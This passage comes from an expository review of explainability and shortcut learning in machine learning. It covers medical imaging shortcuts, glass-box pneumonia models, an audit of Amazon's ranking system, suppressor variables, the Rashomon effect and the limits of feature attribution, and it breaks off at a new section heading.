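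Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They trained a glass-box model of readable curves. Its AUC on held-out patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the glass-box model came close to them.

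The asthma pattern was easy to see in the new model, as were two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the networks of the 1990s had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well, but nobody noticed because the rule-based model had no rule about it.

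An expert can repair the glass-box model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term barely changes the average prediction, because each curve averages zero over the training patients. Redrawing it is harder, because few asthma patients in the records went without the extra care, so the records don't show how high the risk should be. The model may also have learned part of the pattern from related features, such as wheezing.

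Some of the curves exposed quirks in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute. The researchers checked and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently treated such rates as normal and recorded them as 0, the value for 91% of the patients.

The researchers also trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with such frequent visits were on dialysis and saw medical staff once or twice a week. Like the asthma feature, the visit count partly measured how much care a patient was getting.

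### Jumps in risk at round numbers

The pneumonia model's curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues thought that retirement might explain the first, through changes in activity or health insurance. They suggested that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that it might not be real, since the curve was less certain at that age.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched systematically for sudden jumps in patients' risk. Doctors often begin a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. The risk without treatment presumably changes smoothly as the measurement gets worse, so a sudden change at a round number suggests that the treatment changes there. If doctors begin too late, the risk climbs until the threshold and then drops, and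 some patients who die just below the threshold might have lived with treatment.

The researchers looked for two shapes in the curves of a glass-box model. One was a jump. To test for it, they replaced the jump in the fitted curve f with a straight slope, which gave a second curve f̃, and compared how well the two fitted the patients' outcomes:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

X is the patients' measurements and Y is whether they died. A large positive T is evidence for the jump. The other shape was a peak, where the risk rises and then falls as a measurement gets worse. They ignored valleys because a valley usually marks the healthy range. They also refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data to see which shapes were stable.

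In the pneumonia records, the risk of death rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. The risk was lower for patients with creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) above 5 mg/dL, even though such a level indicates advanced kidney disease. Lengerich and colleagues also measured the patterns that the 2015 model had exposed. The odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, a 20% reduction in the odds corresponds to a risk of 8.9%.

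To find out whether treatment could explain such shapes, the researchers examined three sets of intensive-care records that one hospital had collected over three decades. They used the newest set, which covers 76,540 hospital stays, to see which treatments patients had received. In all three sets, the risk of death rose when blood sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but fell again at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest records, treatment with water and electrolytes also became more common at 150. The risk from high creatinine peaked between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

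The older records showed jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, which smoothed out over the decades. A jump at 80 appeared in all three sets.

The match between the risk curves and the treatment records supports the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the treatments lowered the risk, or that patients with milder abnormalities would benefit from them. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing cause and effect will require prospective studies, which follow new patients. Existing records can sometimes provide better evidence too. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) explains a method for cases where treatment depends on whether a measurement crosses a threshold set in advance. Researchers compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. If the two groups are otherwise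 alike, a difference in their outcomes is evidence of the treatment's effect. Researchers could use jumps in a glass-box curve to choose which thresholds to examine this way.

### Recognising the hospital from an X-ray

A glass-box model works well for a table with 46 named features, but an X-ray has thousands of pixels, and a single pixel has no fixed meaning. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues cite as an example of shortcut learning. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University.

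A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. On the held-out images from Mount Sinai alone the AUC was 0.805, and on those from the NIH alone it was 0.733, so the network could only have reached 0.931 on the combined images by giving higher scores to images from Mount Sinai. More than 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with about a fifth of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images show, gives an AUC of 0.861.

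To see how a network might recognise which hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues trained another network to do only that. It was right for more than 99.9% of the held-out images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They then made activation maps, which are heatmaps that show how strongly each region of an image counts towards an answer. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. Of the 49 regions in a map, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would not have removed the shortcut.

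These maps explain the network that recognised hospitals, but the pneumonia detector might have worked differently, so the researchers tested the shortcut directly. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
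|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the detector did better on held-out images and worse on images from Indiana. This is much better evidence than the maps, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect on the detector. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

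Training and using a network at a single hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. Another network could tell with 100% accuracy whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images afterwards.

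Zech and colleagues also warn about shortcuts that work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might score well everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 detectors

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. They had often taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so the networks could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

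Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mainly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second took both positive and negative images from the region around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on the second. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did well on held-out images from the same dataset and poorly on the first dataset.

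DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the drop. The networks might have been too complex, or the positive images from publications might have shown clearer signs of disease than those from Spanish patients. But simpler models had just as large a drop, and the drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then used two kinds of explanation to find the shortcuts. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added to the images, the image edges and the outline of the heart. For the second kind, the researchers trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease. It also frequently added or removed side markers and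 changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the images work as counterfactual explanations. However, the generator changed many things at once, so the images do not show how much each change mattered.

The researchers edited single features of the images to see how the predictions changed. Swapping the side markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image moved the predictions in the expected direction. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect, so editing alone did not explain the change. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which is consistent with patients being positioned differently in the two sources.

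A detector can also pass a test at an outside hospital by using shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. If men were more likely to test positive in both places, for example, a detector could gain from recognising men. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their detectors' performance. They established that about half of that performance did not carry over to new hospitals. It is less certain how much of the other half came from shortcuts, because they showed that shortcuts were available but did not measure how much the detectors gained from them.

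### Silence in recordings of speech

Researchers also hope to diagnose diseases from recordings of speech. In one widely used collection, an earlier study detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar problems in five other collections. They used software to find the parts of each recording without speech, joined these together and trained classifiers on them. They trained other classifiers on the full recordings, and tested both sets of classifiers on speakers who were not in the training data.

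The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Each score is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is. The classifiers in the table used features from wav2vec 2.0, a network that turns sound into lists of numbers. One collection, UCLASS, contains only recordings of people who stutter, so the task there was to identify where each recording was made.

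| Collection | Task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

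For TORGO and UCLASS, silence was at least as useful as speech, but removing background noise made the silence much less useful. This is consistent with the classifiers relying on the sound of the room or the equipment. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, so some of the information in TORGO's silent parts may reflect the disorder. TORGO also has so few speakers that the test set contained only about three.

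The depression result is weaker than it looks because 209 of the 275 speakers in that collection were not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. With another set of features, the classifiers scored 0.66 on the full recordings and 0.67 on the silent parts, which may only mean that neither classifier had learned much. In both Parkinson's collections, classifiers scored lower on silence than on speech, although for Neurovoz the gap almost disappeared with the two other sets of features that Jouaiti and Ma tried.

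They also computed Shapley values for TORGO, using 88 standard measurements of the voice. The most important ones concerned loudness, which depends on the distance to the microphone and the recording level as well as on the speaker. When they made all the recordings equally loud and repeated the experiment, the score for silence was 0.92, up from 0.90, and different measurements had the highest Shapley values. The first explanation may have been accurate, but removing the differences in loudness did not remove the problem, because the silent parts contained other clues.

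### Auditing Amazon's ranking from outside

All these auditors could train the models themselves or run them on edited inputs, but journalists and regulators who investigate a company often see only what its system shows to the public. They can collect examples of the system's inputs and outputs, train their own model to imitate it, called a mimic or surrogate model, and explain that model instead.

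The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, describes an audit of this kind in *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021). In 2019, Amazon had assured US lawmakers that it ignored brand ownership when ranking products, but some sellers doubted this. The reporters ran 3,492 popular searches and recorded the first page of results for each.

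Some of the evidence in The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own “Brands” First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021) did not require a model. Amazon's own brands and products sold exclusively on Amazon had a share of the top positions far above their share of the products. In a survey of 1,000 adults for the same story, only 17% expected Amazon to put its own products first.

The reporters then trained stand-in models to predict Amazon's rankings from facts about the products. Whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive was an important predictor. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Amazon Puts Its Own 'Brands' First*, star ratings and review counts were little better than a coin toss at predicting which product came first.

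An explanation of a stand-in can be wrong about the real system if the stand-in works differently from the system or if the explanation describes the stand-in poorly. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) used The Markup's data to examine the first problem. They trained five stand-ins: a random forest with The Markup's settings, another with standard settings, and three versions of logistic regression. All five predicted Amazon's choices about equally well, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72.

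The two random forests standing in for Amazon's system were equally accurate, but their SHAP explanations differed. In the one with The Markup's settings, the most important features were the product's reviews and whether the brand was Amazon's. The importances were different in the other. Accuracy therefore doesn't show which stand-in works most like Amazon's system, and Amazon could respond to such an audit by choosing a stand-in whose explanation looks better. It would have a harder time disputing the count of top positions, which doesn't depend on a stand-in.

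Rawal and colleagues propose a method that uses only the outputs the auditor has already collected. It approximates the system's output C(x) for a product x by a sum of scores, one for each known feature:

C(x) ≈ F( Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G )

The sum runs over the features that the auditor knows, G is a constant, and F converts the total into a probability. Training hides features at random so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate whichever ones are known. The score fⱼ(xⱼ) measures how much learning the value of feature j should change one's guess about the output. On the Amazon data, the method also ranked Amazon's brand as the most important feature, and it gave high importance to whether Amazon was the seller, which the explanations of the stand-ins had missed.

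The researchers present this as an explanation of Amazon's system without a stand-in model, but the formula is itself a model fitted to Amazon's outputs. It does avoid testing artificial products on an imitation of the system. However, its scores measure association, so "sold by Amazon" could score highly because of a related factor, such as faster delivery. The finding is a good reason to investigate further but doesn't show that Amazon's system uses the seller's identity.

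A more direct test would be to change a product's brand or seller in Amazon's ranking system, leave everything else the same, and see whether its position changes. The Markup could not do this. Regulators may not be able to either, since Rawal and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act gives them access to a system's outputs on existing data but does not always let them test new inputs. Even an auditor who can query the real model has to be careful, because its owner can deliberately make explanations of it misleading.

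## What can be inferred from an explanation

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead someone who uses it to draw conclusions about the data or the world. The source tag on the horse pictures and the low death rate of asthma patients were real patterns in the data that researchers could confirm by counting. But a model can depend on a feature that is unrelated to the label, and two models that always make the same predictions can get different explanations.

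### Features that cancel noise

Suppose that one microphone records a voice, y, together with the hum of a fridge, n. A second microphone, right next to the fridge, records only the hum:

x₁ = y + n  
x₂ = n

The voice and the hum are independent, and both average zero. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the voice exactly. When the voice is y = 1 and the hum is n = 2, the microphones record 3 and 2, and the model returns 1. With the average recording as the baseline, the Shapley values are +3 for the first microphone and −2 for the second.

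The score of −2 describes the model correctly, because changing x₂ alone would change the output. But x₂, the second recording, carries no information about the voice by itself. It is a suppressor, meaning that the model uses it only to cancel the hum in x₁.

The example goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, used a more general version of it to work out what the common explanation methods return. In their version the label is −1 or 1, and the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

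w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as strong as the noise in x₂, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the informative feature. Looking only at the highest scores therefore doesn't solve the problem.

SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all attribute importance to the suppressor, x₂. So does permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values increases a model's error. Reading the weights of a glass-box model has the same problem, because the weight on x₂ is also large.

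The methods that gave the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the model. The simplest, from Haufe and colleagues, computes the covariance between the model's output and each feature. In the microphone example, the output equals the voice, which is independent of the hum, so the covariance with x₂ is zero. An analyst who finds that a feature has a high attribution but a covariance near zero has reason to suspect that it is a suppressor.

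A counterfactual explanation can mislead someone who acts on such a feature. The nearest input that makes the model return 0 instead of 1 is x₁ = x₂ = 2.5, which means turning the first recording down by 0.5 and the second up by 0.5. But a louder fridge would add the same amount to both recordings and leave the output unchanged. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes more generally that a counterfactual may recommend changing a suppressor even though this can't affect the target in the real world.

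An auditor can also misread a suppressor. Suppose a model uses a patient's sex only to adjust a blood measurement whose normal range differs between men and women. Sex could then get a high score even if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

Wilming and colleagues count it as a failure when a method assigns importance to a suppressor, because they define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. That definition is too narrow for some purposes. If the label is whether two tossed coins match, neither coin alone is associated with the label, so neither counts as important, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues leave such interactions for future work. A score of zero for x₂ would also mislead someone auditing the microphone model.

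It is unclear how often suppressors cause problems in practice. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that methods including SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation failed to identify suppressors as unimportant. But the researchers deliberately built suppressors into that data, and they say the effect in real applications is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. A 2026 experiment used planted watermarks to examine what heatmaps show in images.

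### Equally accurate models

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, like the readings of two perfect thermometers in the same room. All weighted sums of x₁ and x₂ whose weights add up to 1 then make the same predictions. The table shows the Shapley values of three such models when both features are 2 and each feature's average is 0.

| Model | Prediction | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
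| x₁ | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 2 | +10 | −8 |

Each score accurately describes its own model. The models would produce different outputs if someone held a flame to the first thermometer, but no held-out data from the room can distinguish them.

Real features are rarely identical, but they often overlap enough that models using different features predict about equally well. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times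 on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against statisticians who choose a model of how nature produced the data and then interpret its coefficients. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) summarises his argument that if many models fit the data equally well, the statistician can't determine which of them generated it. The same argument applies to explanations, since the stand-ins for Amazon's ranking system were equally accurate but had different SHAP explanations.

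One response is to explain all the good models at once. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a reference model and collect every model in a chosen class F whose expected error is at most ε higher:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε }

They call this the Rashomon set. For each model in it, they measure reliance on a feature by scrambling that feature and dividing the new error by the original error. A reliance of 1 means scrambling makes no difference to the error, and 2 means it doubles the error. They report the lowest and highest reliance in the set.

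The range of reliance on x₁ depends heavily on which models the analyst allows. In the thermometer example, suppose the label is the temperature plus noise, and that the temperature and the noise each have a variance of 1. All the models above then have a mean squared error of 1. Scrambling x₁ raises the error of the model x₁ to 3, because the difference between two unrelated readings has a variance of 2. It raises the error of the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 to 1.5 and does not change the error of the model x₂. If the class allows only weights between 0 and 1, the reliance on x₁ therefore ranges from 1 to 3. But the model 5x₁ − 4x₂ has a reliance of 51, and larger weights would push it higher.

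Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Fisher and colleagues had the tool's scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and examined models that predicted those scores from five facts about each defendant. They included models with errors up to about 10% above the reference model's.

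| Scrambled features | Reliance of the reference model | Range over all good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

The ranges don't overlap, since scrambling race and sex raises the error of any good model in the class by at most 56%, while scrambling the other three features raises it by at least 77%. This is better evidence than the reference model alone could give, but applying it to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. The grouping is also open to dispute because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, prior convictions for minor offences can act as a proxy for race when police arrest some groups more than others.

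They also tested in simulations whether the range contains the reliance of the true relationship between features and outcome, by fitting straight-line models to curved relationships. With an allowance for sampling error, the range reliably contained it up to a moderate amount of curvature. The usual interval, based on one best model, began to fail sooner but was only a quarter to half as wide. With strong curvature both failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals tightened around the wrong answer. When they wrote, nobody had a way to compute the range for neural networks. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also reports that importance measures computed over sets of near-best models are not stable.

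### True to the model or true to the data

Another response is to change the attribution so that correlated features share the credit. The calculations above use the interventional version of Shapley values, in which the unknown features vary independently of the known ones. In the observational version, they vary with the known ones as they do in the data. For the thermometers, knowing either reading is as good as knowing both, so the observational version gives +1 to each feature for all three models in the table.

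Critics rightly object that the interventional version runs the model on inputs that can't occur, such as conflicting readings from two perfect thermometers, and that the observational version gives credit to features the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey note that the versions are certain to agree only when the features are independent of each other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between them a source of controversy.

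Chen and colleagues also tested an alternative to observational values in their experiment with 40 relevant genes. They had trained the first model with a method that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. When they used a method that spreads the weight over the group, interventional values recovered the relevant genes about as well as observational values had for the first model. In the thermometer example, this amounts to choosing (x₁ + x₂)/2 over x₁. This approach took seconds on a laptop, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

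The observational version doesn't remove suppressors, though, so calling it "true to the data" is an overstatement. In the microphone example, suppose the voice and the hum are both normally distributed with the same variance. Given only x₁ = 3, the best guess for the voice is 1.5, because on average half of what the first microphone records is hum. Given only x₂, the best guess is 0, and given both it is 1. Adding x₂ last therefore lowers the expected output by 0.5, and adding it first changes nothing. The score for x₂ is the average of these two changes, −0.25, which is closer to zero than −2 but still not zero. The first microphone gets +1.25.

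### What scores can't guarantee about the model

Both microphone scores were at least right about the model, in that changing either recording changes its output. Scores are easy to get right in this way when the model is linear, as it was here. For more flexible models, a Shapley value may not even show whether raising a feature raises the output.

A model f uses only income to predict whether an applicant will get a loan. The applicant's income is 50 and the baseline income is 20, both in thousands of pounds. An explanation method has to return scores that add up to the difference between the model's outputs for these two incomes. Since income is the only feature, its score must be f(50) − f(20).

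| Model | Output at 20 | Output at 50 | Score | Effect of earning slightly more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which rises steadily | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | Output rises |
| B, which peaks at an income of 40 and then falls | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | Output falls |
| C, which matches A from 45 to 55 but is high at 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | Output rises |

Models A and B have the same score, but an applicant should respond to them in opposite ways. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant's income, but their scores have opposite signs.

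Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs always exist under broad conditions. Their theorem, published in a journal in 2024, covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

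SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the question must concern how the output depends on a feature within some distance δ of its current value, while the baseline includes nearby values outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour of the output inside the range, it contains models that match that behaviour and continue outside the range in every way that can be built from two linear pieces. Moderately large neural networks meet this second condition when the behaviour inside the range is piecewise linear, as "rising" or "falling" can be.

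Now pick any two behaviours inside the range, such as rising and falling, and any rule that decides between them from the scores alone. Let specificity be the probability that the rule is right about a model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss is right half the time in both cases, so its two success rates add up to 1. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

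The theorem rules out a guarantee over all models in the class, but scores may still be informative about the models that training usually produces. It also doesn't apply when someone knows that the model is simple. For a linear model, the scores reveal how each feature affects the output. The theorem limits what a person can infer from the scores of SHAP and integrated gradients, which both satisfy completeness and linearity. It doesn't show that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable conditions together, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it.

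Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the survival result. Under the theorem's assumptions, a Shapley value of zero is compatible with a large effect.

The researchers also tested whether the same problem arises with ordinary trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then compared the explanation scores with how the output changed when they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding features to which the output was sensitive. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better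 on tabular data but not on images.

The image results are less relevant to the audits in earlier sections than they may seem, because the tests treated each pixel as a feature, whereas people who read heatmaps look for regions such as the source tag. But the theorem also applies to groups of features, so region scores have no guarantee either.

Direct queries do come with one. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, an auditor can try random values of it and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the auditor wants to detect changes of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that there is a test with n queries that never gives a false alarm and detects a sensitive model with probability

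1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a detection rate of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries, which is practical for most models, but a watermark of thousands of pixels would require too many without further assumptions. The method also requires a value for L, which is rarely known for a neural network. An auditor who already suspects a particular watermark can remove it instead, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

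### Features that predict and features that cause

One can know exactly how a model's output responds to each feature and still not know how the outcome itself would respond. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with small causal diagrams. The table applies them to an invented model that predicts crop growth, assuming that rain affects growth only through soil moisture.

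| Feature | Relation to growth | Useful to the model? | Would changing it change growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | Direct cause | Yes | Yes |
| Soil moisture | Direct cause, itself caused by rain | Yes | Yes |
| Rain, if the model also has soil moisture | Indirect cause | No | Yes |
| Umbrella sales, if the model also has rainfall | Shares a cause with growth | No | No |
| Weight of the harvest | Consequence of growth | Yes | No |
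| Farm profit | Consequence of growth and of fertiliser prices | Yes | No |

A farmer who used the model's feature scores to decide what to change would ignore rain, and therefore irrigation, and might put stones in the harvest baskets to try to grow more.

Flaxman and colleagues tested this on a real marketing experiment, in which a retailer randomly chose which customers to email and recorded who then visited its website. They added a column to the data containing the outcome with a little noise. This column is a leak, since it wouldn't be available at prediction time, and changing it can't make anyone visit a website. A model trained on the data had an AUC of 0.998. SHAP accurately ranked the leak as the model's most important feature, but that ranking was useless as marketing advice.

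The researchers propose their own method, FADO, which is meant to find causes instead. It is a neural network trained on simulated tables whose causes are known. Given a new table, it estimates how much the outcome would change if each feature were moved from one standard deviation below its average to one above. On simulated tables, the correlation between its estimates and the true effects ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the kind of table. For SHAP, the range was 0.34 to 0.64, and the plain correlation of each feature with the outcome did at least as well as SHAP on every kind of table. However, FADO had an advantage because the test tables came from the same kinds of simulation as its training tables.

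FADO also gave the wrong result on the marketing data. It estimated a large effect for the leak (1.03 standard deviations of the outcome) and almost none for the email (−0.01). An established method for estimating causal effects also found a large effect for the leak. Only someone who knew how the column got into the table could tell that it was a leak.

Data alone can't answer some causal questions. Suppose x and y are both normally distributed with a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Moving x from −1 to 1 raises y by 1 if x influences y, but doesn't change y if y influences x. The data would look the same in both cases, however many rows there were. When FADO can't tell such cases apart, training leads it towards an average of the possible effects, weighted by how common each was in its simulations. If both directions were equally common, that average would be 0.5, although the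 true effect is either 1 or 0.

Predictive importance can still measure causal effect under the right conditions. Fisher and colleagues show this for a treatment that each patient either receives or doesn't. They assume that the model returns the true average outcome for every kind of patient, that treated and untreated patients of the same kind are otherwise comparable, and that every kind includes both treated and untreated patients. The model's reliance on the treatment then depends on how large the treatment's effect is, how much that effect varies between patients, how common the treatment is, and how much outcomes vary for other reasons. The pneumonia data don't meet the comparability condition for intensive care, because hospitals chose who received it for reasons the records don't fully capture.

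### From a good model to a mechanism

Scientists who explain a model usually hope to learn how the phenomenon it predicts works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can't establish this, however good both are. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither check tests the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causes and mechanisms, so even together they can't confirm a claim about that structure.

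The COVID-19 detectors that used side markers on X-rays are one of three cases, each harder to detect than the last. Faithful explanations showed reliance on the markers in the same way as reliance on cloudy lungs. Identifying the markers as a shortcut required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

In the next case, the shortcut works everywhere that anyone can test. Suppose that in every hospital, ill patients lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A model that detects the posture and a model that detects the disease would make the same predictions on every available image. Adding another hospital would expose the shortcut only if it broke the pattern. A single image of an ill patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish the two models, but by assumption no hospital has one. Researchers would have to create it, either by editing an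 existing image or by finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital that they can't get from the model.

The last case involves no shortcuts. A shop assistant stacks cans in a triangle, with one can in the top row, two in the next and so on, and a model predicts the total for any number of rows n. The assistant adds row after row, while the model computes n(n + 1)/2. Both get the same total for every n, such as 5,050 for 100 rows. A faithful explanation of the model would describe a multiplication and a division, neither of which happens in the shop. Another model might add row by row, and a faithful explanation of that model would also be true of the shop. But a scientist who had only one of the models would have the same evidence in both situations, perfect predictions and a faithful explanation. Oh and Jin conclude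 that if the scientist's belief about the shop were true, it would be true by luck.

I find the argument convincing for inner workings, but less so for how outcomes depend on inputs. Both can-counting models imply that an eleventh row adds 11 cans, and that is true in the shop. If a model is right even when somebody deliberately sets its inputs, a faithful account of how its output responds to them also holds for the phenomenon. Oh and Jin include such "what if" relations in their definition of structure, and their last case doesn't show that these can't be inferred. In practice, there is seldom evidence that a model trained only on records is right when inputs are set deliberately. The marketing model, for example, would fail if someone edited the leak.

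One possible solution is to build causal knowledge into the model, for instance by forcing it to compute a diagnosis only from certain lung findings. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then comes from the people who built it in. The constraint also stops at some level of detail, so a model that must base its diagnosis on the right findings can still compute each of them in a way that has nothing to do with the body.

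### Track records and hypotheses

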